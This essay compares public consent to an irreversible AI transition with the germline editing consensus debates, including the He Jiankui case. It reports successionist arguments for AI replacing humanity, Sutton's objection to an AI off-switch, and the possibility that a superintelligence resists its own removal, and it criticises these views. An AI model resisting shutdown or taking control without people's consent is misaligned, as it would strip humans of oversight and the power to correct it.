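# What Legitimate Public Consent to an Irreversible AI Transition Would Require, Judged by the Germline Editing Debates

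## The transition in question and what it means to consent to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may bring about a species-level transition, meaning a change in what humanity is, or in whether humans direct their own future, that affects everyone and may be permanent. People who expect one usually reason from the idea of superintelligence, an AI system that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think it might come from recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. Teslo (2026) writes in *Handing over humanity* of finding, within three weeks of moving to San Francisco, that many people in the city's AI circles think this process is only months away.

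An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other future for humanity once superintelligence existed. Teslo found it hard to see how the consent of most of humanity fits into such a plan. How it fits is hard to say because writers on the subject treat three different changes as one and use "consent" for several kinds of agreement that permit different things.

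### Integration, handover and succession

Integration means joining human minds or bodies with AI systems, for example through brain implants, so widely that living without it is no longer a real option. Its advocates are mostly transhumanists, who want people to use technology to improve on the human organism. The futurist Ray Kurzweil argued in 2005 that technical progress would become too fast for any unenhanced mind to follow, and Elon Musk has said that he founded the implant company Neuralink to help humanity merge with AI. Integration is appealing partly because the people who result from it would be continuous with us, and partly because each step can begin as a person's choice about their own body.

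Not every transhumanist supports building superintelligent machines. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, defends gradual, democratic human enhancement but opposes creating "completely alien machine minds". The bioethicist Nick Agar argued in 2010 that radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from ours. He thought they would threaten our autonomy even if they wished us well, because we would still be ruled by beings we could not understand. Hughes thinks this argument is weak against enhanced humans but strong against superintelligence.

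In a handover, humans survive and may live very comfortably, but AI systems make the decisions that set the course of civilization. The essayist Scott Alexander distinguished this idea from succession in October 2026. According to the summary in *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026), a successionist wants AI to rule even if it overrides human interests, while a "handoverist" puts human interests first and thinks they may be best served by putting aligned AIs in charge, meaning AIs whose goals fit what humans want from them. Alexander finds handover plausible. In his boldest version, people who have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is aligned ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. That version depends on their having good reason to be satisfied, and Teslo doubts that anyone could determine that such an AI is aligned.

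She puts support for some version of handover at 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies, and higher among core staff inside them. These figures are only her impression from conversations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, lists several prominent people who reject the idea outright, including the researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, infers that Amodei does support it, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

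Mowshowitz thinks the denial matches Amodei's public record, but he objects that the companies that disavow handover have no other plan for living with superintelligence. Barak, for instance, proposes using monitored, aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones below the level at which they would endanger the world. This requires a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz considers every alternative to handover worse, except not building superintelligence at all. If he is right, a public that agreed to superintelligence would in effect be agreeing to a handover, whatever the builders said they intended.

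A handover can also happen without a decision. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, writes that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines, and they could pass a few at a time. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that organizations end up giving more and more of themselves to the technology, whatever their original goals. If the handover happens gradually like this, there is no particular day on which anyone could put the question to the public.

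Succession is the replacement of humans by AI systems as the beings that hold power or carry on civilization. The best account of people who want it is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), in which Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The organizer, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, devoted it to the "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. Attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy on AI. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, and opinion in the room varied, so the guest list is evidence of interest in succession but does not commit any company to it. Still, when former congressman Brad Carson said there that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the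 country where most people disagreed with him.

### The case for succession

Faggella argues that value lies in consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral worth. He compares consciousness to a flame, perhaps the rarest thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and could have forms of bliss and moral value that no human brain can reach, then he thinks loyalty to humanity would be misplaced, and preserving the species exactly as it is would tie our moral aspirations forever to the human genome. Some successionists add that aligning AI with human values is itself wrong, because it holds a possible moral superior down to our level. Google's co-founder Larry Page took a similar position in 2015 when he accused Musk of "speciesism", an unjustified preference for one's own species.

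Others reach the same view for different reasons. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work in AI, likens AIs to children. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing. Effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, puts its faith in what it sees as the universe's drive toward ever more intelligent systems and has, in Verdon's words, "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *the silicon man*, compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. She concedes that any humans left over would rightly feel marginalized. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel over drinks that he could accept human extinction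 because AIs learn from human text, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

The flame argument works only if AI systems are conscious, and no accepted test can show whether they are. If they are not, succession would put the flame out, which is the worst possible result on the argument's own terms. Samuel makes the more basic objection that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans whether or not they matter from a cosmic perspective. A successionist can reply that the same reasoning would excuse any group that cared only about itself, and philosophers will not settle this dispute soon.

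The question of permission does not have to wait for them, though. Even a sound argument that an outcome would be better gives nobody the right to bring it about over the objections of the people it would replace. A surgeon who is right about an operation still needs the patient's consent. Faggella partly concedes this. In a report of an earlier symposium in San Francisco, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he describes the moral aim of advanced AI as an intelligence that "you would gladly prefer" to see determine the future of life. But he is predicting what a thoughtful person would prefer on meeting such a being. Nobody has yet expressed that preference on humanity's behalf, and predicting that people would agree does not amount to having their agreement.

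*The Memetics of AI Successionism* proposes that successionist views spread because AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and an ideology that presents human replacement as heroic or inevitable relieves that pain. If this is right, it is a reason to distrust one's own comfort with the idea, but it doesn't settle whether the arguments for it are sound.

In practice the three changes overlap. The Trajectory, Faggella's podcast, treats advanced AI and "man-machine merger" as parts of one expansion of life beyond humanity. A biologist at the New York gathering wanted to have AI work out the best way to merge with humans, and then let it control its own evolution and ours. Only a select group of people would make it through. His plan would integrate a few people with AI and hand over control on behalf of everybody, and for those who do not make it through, the result would be hard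 to distinguish from succession.

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label obscures a larger group in Silicon Valley who reject replacement by AI but want "posthumans", transformed versions of themselves, to take over from the biological species. Even if Torres's account of this group is only partly right, it raises a problem for consent. A person who agrees to an implant has not agreed to the end of unaltered human beings, although enough such agreements might bring it about.

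### Heritable editing as the closest precedent

Heritable (germline) editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or early embryos so that descendants inherit the change. The usual tool, CRISPR, uses a short strand of RNA to guide an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell's repair of the cut either disables the gene or writes in a new sequence. An edit to a sick adult's blood cells ends with that patient, but an edit to an embryo of one or a few cells can pass into every tissue, including the cells that will later make eggs or sperm. The enzyme sometimes cuts in the wrong place or alters only some of the embryo's cells. In 2015 an international summit of scientists declared that no one should proceed without "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls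 whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV.

Germline editing has produced a longer argument about permission to change the species than any other technology, and it closely resembles AI in the ways that make permission difficult. The people most affected cannot be asked, since they do not exist yet. The change may be permanent, because carriers can have children before anyone discovers a fault, and no decent authority could forbid them to. Private actors can also start it. He Jiankui needed a laboratory and some willing couples. An AI company needs far more money, but it too can begin without asking anyone outside its own country's jurisdiction.

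The comparison is weak in other ways, most of all in scale. Editing an embryo directly affects one family, and the change spreads only by descent, over generations, while other families carry on as before. A superintelligence would affect everyone from the beginning, including people who had refused it. Parents also have a claim in the germline debate because they are deciding about their own children, and no AI developer has a comparable relationship to the rest of humanity. A species-level AI transition should therefore require at least as much permission as heritable editing does.

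A consent requirement would also be harder to enforce for AI than for germline editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so few people lose much by waiting for agreement on editing. AI developers promise benefits to nearly everybody and are racing one another, so a condition that held back every embryologist might not hold back any AI company. A law can specify the transfer of an edited embryo to a womb, which a clinic performs on a known date, but a gradual handover to AI has no such moment. Unlike an edited child, who gains no power over anyone, a superintelligence might also be able to prevent its own removal.

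### Consent, authorization and legitimacy

Consent is a person's permission that makes acceptable an act that would otherwise wrong them. For example, a patient's consent makes an operation surgery rather than assault. Consent does this only if the person understands roughly what will happen and is free to refuse. It covers only the person who gives it, so my consent does not permit an operation on my neighbor.

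Eight billion people will never all agree, so groups rely on authorization, which is permission from a body or procedure entitled to decide for everyone in the group, including those who disagree. Legitimacy is this right to decide for others. An act is legal if the law allows it, popular if many people like it, and backed by consensus if agreement is so wide that no large part of the group still objects.

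Suppose a town wants a reservoir. The council follows the statute and holds a referendum, and 60 percent of voters choose to flood a nearby valley. The decision is legal, and it is popular in the town. If a referendum is how the town properly settles such matters, the decision is also authorized, and it binds a farmer in the valley who voted no, even though she has not consented to it. There is no consensus either, since 40 percent of voters were opposed. A village downstream, outside the town's boundary, will lose its river. The villagers had no vote for the council or in the referendum, and the council had no right to settle the matter for them, so the decision is not legitimate toward the village, however large the majority in the town.

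Superintelligence would affect nearly everyone. A company that trains such a system within the law of its own country is acting legally, but that doesn't mean it has the public's consent. A national legislature that approved the project could claim to have authorized it for that nation's citizens, but most of humanity would still be subject to a decision they had not authorized.

The builders cannot currently claim popularity either. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. In that survey, 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 percent rejected life in a world run by superintelligent AI. These figures count heavily against any claim that the public has quietly accepted a handover. But even the opposite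 results would not have been permission, because the respondents were giving an opinion about an imagined future, came from one country, and had no reason to think their answers would bind anybody.

Which kind of permission is relevant also depends on the change. Integration starts with acts that individual consent can cover, such as one patient's implant, but that consent is no longer enough once people who would rather decline cannot live an ordinary life without integrating. A handover is a collective act from the start, so only a body with the right to decide for everyone the AI would govern could authorize it. It is not clear that any body could have the right to authorize succession. People ordinarily authorize others to act for a group that continues to exist and can dismiss its agents if they do badly. If humanity authorized its own replacement, it would lose that power and might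 not survive.

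## "Broad societal consensus": what the germline debate demanded

Nobody has a clear right to change the human genome on behalf of everyone who shares it. Scientists had to face this in 2015, after a team at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported trying to repair the gene behind a blood disorder in human embryos. The embryos could not have developed into children, and the team did not try to start a pregnancy. In *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis (2017) writes that the Guangzhou paper prompted the science academies of the United States, Britain and China to hold an International Summit on Human Gene Editing in Washington in December 2015.

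After three days the organizing committee published its conclusions as the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). It wanted laboratory research to continue and considered the existing gene therapy rules adequate for edits that patients do not pass on. But it said it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use" of germline editing until "the relevant safety and efficacy issues have been resolved", after a proper weighing of risks, benefits and alternatives, and until "there is broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The committee counted research on patients as clinical use, so both conditions applied to the first pregnancy as well as to routine treatment.

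A committee of twelve people, chaired by the biologist David Baltimore, wrote this. Its members included Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, and Eric Lander, who headed the Broad Institute, a large genetics research center. Ten were scientists, and the other two, Baylis and Pilar Ossorio, were bioethicists. Half worked in the United States and the rest in Britain, China, Canada and Germany. Their demand for societal consensus may still be right, but because society had not appointed them, it binds others only as far as the arguments for it are good.

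The committee did not define consensus. It said its conditions did not yet hold because nobody had adequately explored the safety issues, the most compelling cases were few, and many nations banned germline modification. Only the bans have much to do with what society thinks. Baylis, the most persistent defender of the phrase, admitted in 2017 that she could not fully answer how we would recognize such a consensus.

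### Who must agree, and about what

A "societal" consensus requires more than agreement among scientists. The committee wanted a continuing international forum that would include patients and their families, people with disabilities, faith leaders and the general public. Geneticists can determine whether an edit is accurate, but they have no special standing to decide whether parents should make it. *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing* argues for public involvement partly on democratic grounds, since society as a whole should decide on such a technology, and partly because experts have fallible knowledge and incomplete values.

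It is harder to tell whether the society in question is one nation or all of humanity. The committee conceded that "each nation ultimately has the authority" to regulate within its borders, but added that all nations share the human genome. It urged caution partly because an alteration would be difficult to remove and would not stay in any single country. If agreement has to be worldwide, one large country that objects can stop everybody. If national agreement is enough, a country can approve changes that its emigrants will pass on elsewhere, among people who had no say in the decision.

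The wording is clearer about what society must agree to, which is a particular proposed application. A society could accept an edit that prevents Huntington's disease and reject one meant to make children taller. Agreement on one use is much easier to reach than agreement on the whole practice, but it may miss what people object to. Someone who thinks it wrong to discard embryos, or to steer human evolution at all, objects to every application equally. Others would accept the first use but fear later ones, since a clinic that can make one edit can make others. If a society approves applications one at a time, it is never asked whether to allow germline editing at all.

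Consensus could also mean either actual agreement or only a fair process for seeking it. *Human genome editing: how to prevent rogue actors* proposes accepting that agreement may never come on some issues, and offering the community a chance to take part and be heard. If a fair discussion ends in disagreement, germline editing stays off limits under the first meaning, but under the second it may go ahead over the objections of people who have been heard. The committee's "unless and until" makes sense only if the committee meant actual agreement.

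Broad consensus could require nearly everyone to favor a proposal, or only that nobody objects strongly enough to keep fighting it. The philosopher John Beatty writes of "no-objection" and "let-stand" decisions, and Baylis offers Beatty's examples as possible models. The Navajo, by his account, discuss an issue until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think it worth pressing their view. Quakers try to discern whether the meeting is called in some direction, although members may not fully agree. Rules like these give great weight to a determined minority and very little to people who don't care. They also work best in small groups such as a Quaker meeting, where a silent member has listened and let the matter go. Many of the people who are silent about germline editing have never heard of it.

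### How consensus became consultation

Fourteen months after the summit, a committee of the two US academies replaced the call for public agreement with a call for public participation. Its report, *Human Genome Editing* (2017), recommended permitting clinical trials of heritable editing only within a regulatory framework that met ten criteria, including that the edit prevent a serious disease and that there be no reasonable alternative. Another criterion was continued reassessment of benefits and risks with broad public input. A separate recommendation asked for such input before anyone considered a trial, but regulators could go ahead without the public's agreement.

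The committee observed that people's values differ so much that it would be surprising if everyone agreed even with its own recommendation. In their chapter on public engagement, the National Academies added that regulators have to balance full participation against "administrative efficiency", so that decisions come in time. They also noted that the US Food and Drug Administration, which would have to approve any trial, weighs medical risks and benefits and has no authority to refuse a product because many people think its purpose immoral. Only a legislature could do that. This is a problem for the 2015 condition, which needs somebody with the power to refuse on moral grounds.

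Baylis called the 2017 report an about-face. In her view, the academies no longer asked whether anyone should edit the germline at all, only whether to allow enhancement as well as therapy. She is right that the public lost its veto, but her criticism is slightly unfair to the committee, which said that heritable editing would be impermissible if nobody could meet its criteria.

In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, set two moral tests instead in *Genome editing and human reproduction* (2018). An edit must serve the welfare of the person born from it, and it must not increase social division or put any group at a disadvantage. The council also wanted "broad, inclusive societal debate" to work out where the public interest lay before anyone moved to change the law. Karen Yeung, who chaired the work, expected some people to "oppose and even abhor" whatever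 her group concluded. If Parliament then legalized the practice, it would do so over their objections and would not need to claim consensus.

The second international summit met in Hong Kong in November 2018, just as news broke of He Jiankui's edited twins. Baltimore again chaired the organizing committee, which included Doudna and three others from 2015. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) still called clinical use irresponsible for now, but it did not mention consensus. Its criteria for allowing clinical use later included only "attention to societal effects". The committee expected public acceptability to vary between jurisdictions and thought it was time to define a "translational pathway", the steps from the laboratory to clinical trials. A few weeks later, the presidents of the two US academies and the Chinese academy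 called in *Science* for broad agreement that would include society as well as scientists. As Baylis pointed out in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* (2019), they meant agreement on the criteria for going ahead, and no longer on whether to do so.

The demand for consensus returned in a narrower, national form in March 2019, when a group of researchers and bioethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. The signatories included Lander, Baylis and Paul Berg, all from the 2015 committee, and Doudna's co-inventor Emmanuelle Charpentier. As the Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* explains, they wanted to temporarily halt the creation of gene-edited children but let laboratory research continue. Before allowing an application, a country would have to establish "broad societal consensus in the nation", a phrase the bioethicist Carolyn Riley Chapman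 quotes in the Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'*.

In the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*, campaigners argued for a legally binding international prohibition and called the group's position on a ban disappointing. The National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* replied that both summits had already called clinical use irresponsible "at this time". That is accurate, but it makes the summits sound more alike than they were, because only the first had made consensus a condition of going further.

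The national wording has a practical advantage because a nation has a legislature that can find out whether its people agree and act on the answer. But it fits badly with the worry in 2015 that an alteration would not stay in one country.

In 2020, an international commission that included Lander again dropped the requirement for consensus. Its task was mainly scientific, and it took no position on whether any nation should permit heritable editing. Its report, the National Academies and the Royal Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, kept "unless and until" for technical reliability, saying that nobody should try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before researchers can make precise changes without unwanted ones. For the public, it recommended "extensive societal dialogue" before a country decides. Researchers could still fail to meet the safety condition, but a government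 could meet the dialogue condition just by holding the discussion.

In *Heritable human genome editing*, Jackie Leach Scully calls such appeals to the public "ritual invocations", although she helped to write the Nuffield Council's report. She asks who would turn a mass of contradictory opinions into "a nationally tolerable consensus", by what method, and why the public should trust them. She also warns that the more effort a government puts into consulting people, the more they will suspect that it has already decided to go ahead, because governments seldom pay for a consultation that might stop them.

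The World Health Organization's expert committee published its governance framework in 2021. According to *An exploration of the perspectives of Dutch adults experiencing a genetic condition* (2025), the organization holds that decisions on heritable editing should reflect citizens' views and values and should not be left to scientists alone. Under this standard, a government must do more than listen to citizens, but it still decides how much weight to give their views.

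### Which consensus did He Jiankui break?

Many of He Jiankui's critics accused him of defying an international consensus. In her Issues in Science and Technology essay, Baylis asked which consensus they meant and found that they equivocated.

Some meant a political consensus. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that binds 29 countries, forbids deliberate changes to the genome of descendants. In a 2014 survey of 39 countries, 25 banned such changes by law and four more did so in official guidelines. If those rules amount to a consensus, He Jiankui broke it. Others meant a consensus among scientists. Baylis doubts there was one, because some scientists wanted a moratorium and others wanted a way forward. Even so, He Jiankui met neither the criteria in the 2017 US report nor those of the Nuffield Council. Still others cited the 2015 summit's demand for broad societal consensus.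 Baltimore repeated that demand, although the committee he chaired in Hong Kong left it out.

The charge of equivocation is fair. He Jiankui did not break a societal consensus, because none existed. He disobeyed an instruction from twelve people at the first summit, who had told scientists to wait for one.

Baylis, by contrast, infers that there is at least a consensus on the importance of consensus, because prominent scholars still treat the 2015 statement as the international consensus. She uses this against R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist on the 2018 committee, who had called a global consensus "simply impossible". But the critics agreed only that nobody should have edited those embryos yet. Agreement to go ahead is harder to get, because people can agree to hold off for different reasons, religious or medical, without sharing a view of what would make editing right.

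Baylis also suspects that scientists really object to consensus because they would have to share decisions with civil society. That may be true of some of them, but it does not answer Charo's question about whether this consensus would be established by majority, polling or voting.

### Consensus as a way of deciding

Baylis's *'Broad societal consensus' on human germline editing* (2016) gives the fullest answer. It borrows a model from the women who camped near the Seneca Army Depot in New York State in 1983 to stop the deployment of nuclear missiles to Europe. Under the rules in their handbook, consensus required that no one feel misunderstood or denied a proper hearing. Participants did not all have to think a decision was the best one, or even be sure that it would work. They had to voice their opinions, look for common ground and help carry out what the group agreed, and they could block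 a decision only on principle. Baylis adds that people who have had a fair hearing and persuaded nobody should recognize that they may be wrong, and should not hold up the group for personal reasons.

Consensus in this sense lies between majority rule and unanimity. Baylis thinks majority rule is ethically suspect for such a decision and calls unanimity an impossible standard. Scientists would have a modest role, acting as what the policy scholar Roger Pielke calls honest brokers, who set out the full range of options and leave the choice to others.

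But the women at Seneca had all come for the same purpose, and any of them could go home, whereas people disagree about germline editing on principle from the start. Someone who believes that embryos have the moral status of persons clearly has a principled objection, so under the Seneca rules she and everyone who shares her belief may block the decision. Either a great many people hold a veto, or somebody has to rule on whose principles count, and Baylis does not say who.

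### Could a divided world agree?

In her essay for the Hastings Center, Chapman says she thinks these divisions are permanent. Some people will always think it wrong to destroy the embryos that a clinic does not select. Some fear that society will do less for people with disabilities once reproduction becomes a matter of choice. Even those who accept edits against serious disease will disagree about what counts as serious, and she asks whether a raised risk of cancer in adulthood would qualify. The same edit might bring one person into the normal range and enhance another. She concludes that consensus "will not be obtainable" and that governments, investors, scientists and well-off organized groups will probably decide where the technology goes. She still wants public engagement, because voters can shape the law.

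Baylis replied beneath the essay that this was too pessimistic. She wrote that societies have reached broad consensus before, citing the rule that researchers may not grow human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days and the prohibition on reproductive cloning. She described consensus as an equilibrium between divergent interests that is always fragile and takes a long time to reach.

The cloning prohibition does not help Chapman much, since it bans something few people wanted to do. The 14-day rule is a better example, because it allows research that some people consider entirely wrong. Those people still object, but where the rule has worked, they have tolerated a limit that others set with their objections in mind. If this counts as consensus, Chapman's list does not prove her conclusion, because people can keep disagreeing about everything on it and still accept a settlement.

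Some skeptics criticize a stricter demand than Baylis makes. *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing*, which reports on a public deliberation in South Africa, questions societal consensus on the grounds that universal agreement is clearly impossible. That is true, but Baylis has said since 2016 that consensus does not mean unanimity.

A settlement that everyone accepts requires that everyone can take part, and in *Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses*, Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues (2021) argue that billions of people cannot. They cite 689 million people living on less than $1.90 a day in 2017, and 43.6 percent of humanity on less than $5.50. People who struggle to feed their families, or who have fled a war, are in no position to deliberate about genomes, yet experts hold up deliberation exercises in the United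 States, Britain, Denmark and France as models for the world. The paper argues that talk of broad societal consensus hides the absence of these people, and that everyone should permanently abandon the phrase. It looks more favorably on a proposed global citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people from many countries would hear evidence and deliberate, because the organizers promise a conversation without claiming it will end in global consensus.

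If billions of people have had no say in a decision, that is a strong reason to disbelieve anyone who announces that humanity has agreed to it, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement for consensus. Under the 2015 rule, nobody may proceed with germline editing without that consensus. Dropping the rule would let editing begin while those people still had no say. Xafis and colleagues find the same exclusion in other forms of public engagement, so asking for dialogue instead of consensus does not solve the problem.

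If the condition is kept, it may never be met. Charo complained that its defenders wanted an indefinite moratorium and would not describe the consensus that could end it. Baylis had herself noted the worry that a moratorium can become a ban. How much this matters depends on what people lose by waiting. A society can defend delaying heritable editing for decades, since most couples at risk already have other options and the delay is hard on only a few. The same delay would be much harder to defend for a technology that might cure common diseases.

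### The most defensible reading

The 14-day rule suggests that "broad societal consensus" can reasonably mean that people widely accept a decision as properly made, including most of those who would have decided otherwise. Opponents may keep their view and campaign to reverse the decision, but no large group feels that others imposed it on them. People who will never agree about embryos can still agree that a decision was legitimate.

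Consensus requires that people actually accept the decision. A fair hearing is probably the best way to earn their acceptance, but a procedure that seems fair to its designers may leave the losing side unconvinced, and then there is no consensus. The hearing must also cover whether to go ahead at all, because people who have only discussed how to regulate a practice have not accepted that anyone should start it. Those who cannot attend need representatives, and a government should not treat their silence as acceptance.

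The 2019 call's geographic requirement was too weak. A nation can set the rules for its own clinics, but people who carry an edit will cross borders, so other nations should at least have had a chance to object and have let the decision stand. This requires far less than worldwide agreement on the merits.

Baylis expects that someone will eventually have to present and defend the claim that a consensus exists. The clinic or company that wants to proceed should not do this. Neither should a committee drawn mainly from the field, because such committees made consensus a condition in 2015 and had stopped asking for it by 2018.

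She describes consensus as a fragile equilibrium that people have to renegotiate if new events upset it. Renegotiation works for a rule about laboratory embryos, because a legislature can tighten it next year. But a heritable edit may stay in a family after the agreement behind it has collapsed, and an irreversible handover to AI would outlast its agreement too. To consent to a permanent step, people would therefore have to understand and accept that they were also giving up the chance to change their minds.

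## Whether the germline demand restrained anyone

The 2015 condition was not legally binding, but many people expected scientists to follow it. Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015) included a prediction that scientists "in most or all countries" would accept the academies' moral authority. Scientists around the world had already observed the limits that a 1975 meeting in California set on an earlier form of gene manipulation. After He Jiankui announced the birth of his edited twins, MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) dismissed the summit's statement as ineffective.

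That verdict is too quick, because a demand for public agreement can succeed in four ways. It can deter people who would otherwise go ahead, shape the law so that courts and regulators enforce it, prompt someone to set up a way to find out whether the public agrees, or hold even when people could make money by ignoring it. A demand can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. The same tests apply to any demand for public consent to superintelligence.

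### The births in Shenzhen

On 10 June 2017, He Jiankui met two couples with fertility problems at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He wanted to recruit them for an experiment on couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Cohen (2019) recounts in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* that he told them he had "some serious things that might be scary" to discuss. He Jiankui's team used CRISPR on the couples' embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that lets HIV enter cells, and then transferred embryos to the womb. According to Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?*, he also doctored laboratory results so that men with HIV could become fathers this way.

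In November 2018, Marchione reported for the Associated Press that He Jiankui said he had altered embryos for seven couples, with one pregnancy by then. A court later revealed the birth of a third edited baby. In a January 2026 interview, He called the three children healthy, but Zimmer (2026) notes in The New York Times that nobody has independently evaluated them.

The experiment was less secret than it first seemed. A public relations specialist hired by He Jiankui counted five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing, according to Cohen. RNZ (2019) reported that they included leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives, an IVF specialist and at least one Chinese politician. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy and objected to the experiment but stayed on as an adviser to He Jiankui's company, as Choi and Marchione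 (2019) found in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*. Shawna Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, cites a report that Michael Deem, then at Rice University, regularly received data about the research subjects during the trial. Deem denies this through his lawyers.

These people matter more than He Jiankui does in judging the demand. No appeal to conscience stops everyone, but the summit had no power of enforcement, so it depended on scientists to restrain one another, and dozens of people had the chance. Mello's objection suggests that disapproval was real but had no consequences for He Jiankui while the work stayed private. The summit had not said whom a worried colleague should tell. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) later argued for a reporting channel in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene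 Editing Experiments Is Needed*.

Disapproval had more effect once the public knew. Within a day of the announcement, more than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars had signed a statement denouncing the trial. On 29 November the Chinese government ordered the team to stop work, and He Jiankui lost his posts at the university and at his company. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. One colleague received two years in prison and another 18 months with probation.

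The court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of "illegal medical practice". According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, it found that none of the three had a license to practice medicine and that they had applied gene editing to assisted reproduction. It could have convicted them on those grounds even if the summit had never met.

The demand for consensus therefore failed to prevent the first edited births. It is less clear whether it prevented later ones. He Jiankui's remains the only publicly known case, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. The demand may have helped to prevent another in the past eight years, but a prison sentence would also deter most doctors, and experiments soon showed another reason to hold back. In 2020, the Columbia University geneticist Dieter Egli and his colleagues fertilized healthy eggs with sperm carrying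 a mutation that causes blindness, then cut the faulty gene with CRISPR. The repair failed in about half of the embryos. Some lost long stretches of DNA and others lost the whole chromosome, consequences that Egli described to Zimmer as "absolutely catastrophic".

A clinic that knew of these results would have had no reason to try CRISPR on an embryo meant for a pregnancy, whatever it thought about consensus. Because embryo testing was available, few patients were asking for embryo editing. We would expect no further births with or without the 2015 statement, so their absence is weak evidence of whether the statement helped.

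### Laws older than the demand

Much of the law against heritable editing was already in place by 2015. European governments had signed the Oviedo Convention in 1997. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* reports a survey of 14 countries that allow research on human embryonic stem cells, 13 of which already prohibited germline modification. According to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, policymakers passed such prohibitions to protect human rights and equality, safeguard children and prevent a new eugenics. These laws were judgments about whether anyone should edit the germline, and legislatures made them before scientists asked.

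Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues published the fullest count of policies on germline editing in 2020, five years after the summit. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, they looked for laws, regulations, guidelines and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. They distinguished editing meant to produce a child from editing that stays in the laboratory.

| Policy in the 96 countries | Editing to start a pregnancy | Editing in the laboratory only |
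|---|---|---|
| Prohibits it outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibits it, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permits it | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy on it | 18 | 56 |

Of the 78 countries that had a policy on heritable editing, 75 (96 percent) prohibited it. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a co-author of the survey calls this a "near consensus" and thinks it shows that a global agreement may be possible. The count refutes the common claim that heritable editing began in a legal vacuum.

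But the 96 percent figure excludes the countries with no policy on heritable editing, which were 28 of the 106 surveyed, and the survey left out nearly half the world's countries. The same account notes that governments seldom pass laws to permit a specific technique. It makes this point about laboratory research, but the point applies equally to pregnancies, so a country with no objection to heritable editing would probably have no policy on it.

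Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021), in *Response to Levrier*, also explained that they had sorted countries by the wording of the texts, without considering how a court might apply them. Some of the texts are weak. RNZ's report on the He Jiankui case described the language in some of these laws, arguably including China's, as "soft". Two of the survey's four authors worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, though they published their tables so anyone could check the classification.

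The survey has no category for countries that will lift their ban once their people agree. The laws are prohibitions that a legislature can repeal by its ordinary procedure, with or without a consensus.

In the United States, anyone who wants to test a new therapy on patients must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2015, Congress has attached a rider, or side condition, to the agency's annual funding. The rider forbids the FDA to spend money on considering any application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification, so nobody can lawfully begin such a trial. It also blocks mitochondrial donation, which Britain allows. The rider became law within weeks of the summit, but the summit did not inspire it, because a House committee had drafted it the previous summer.

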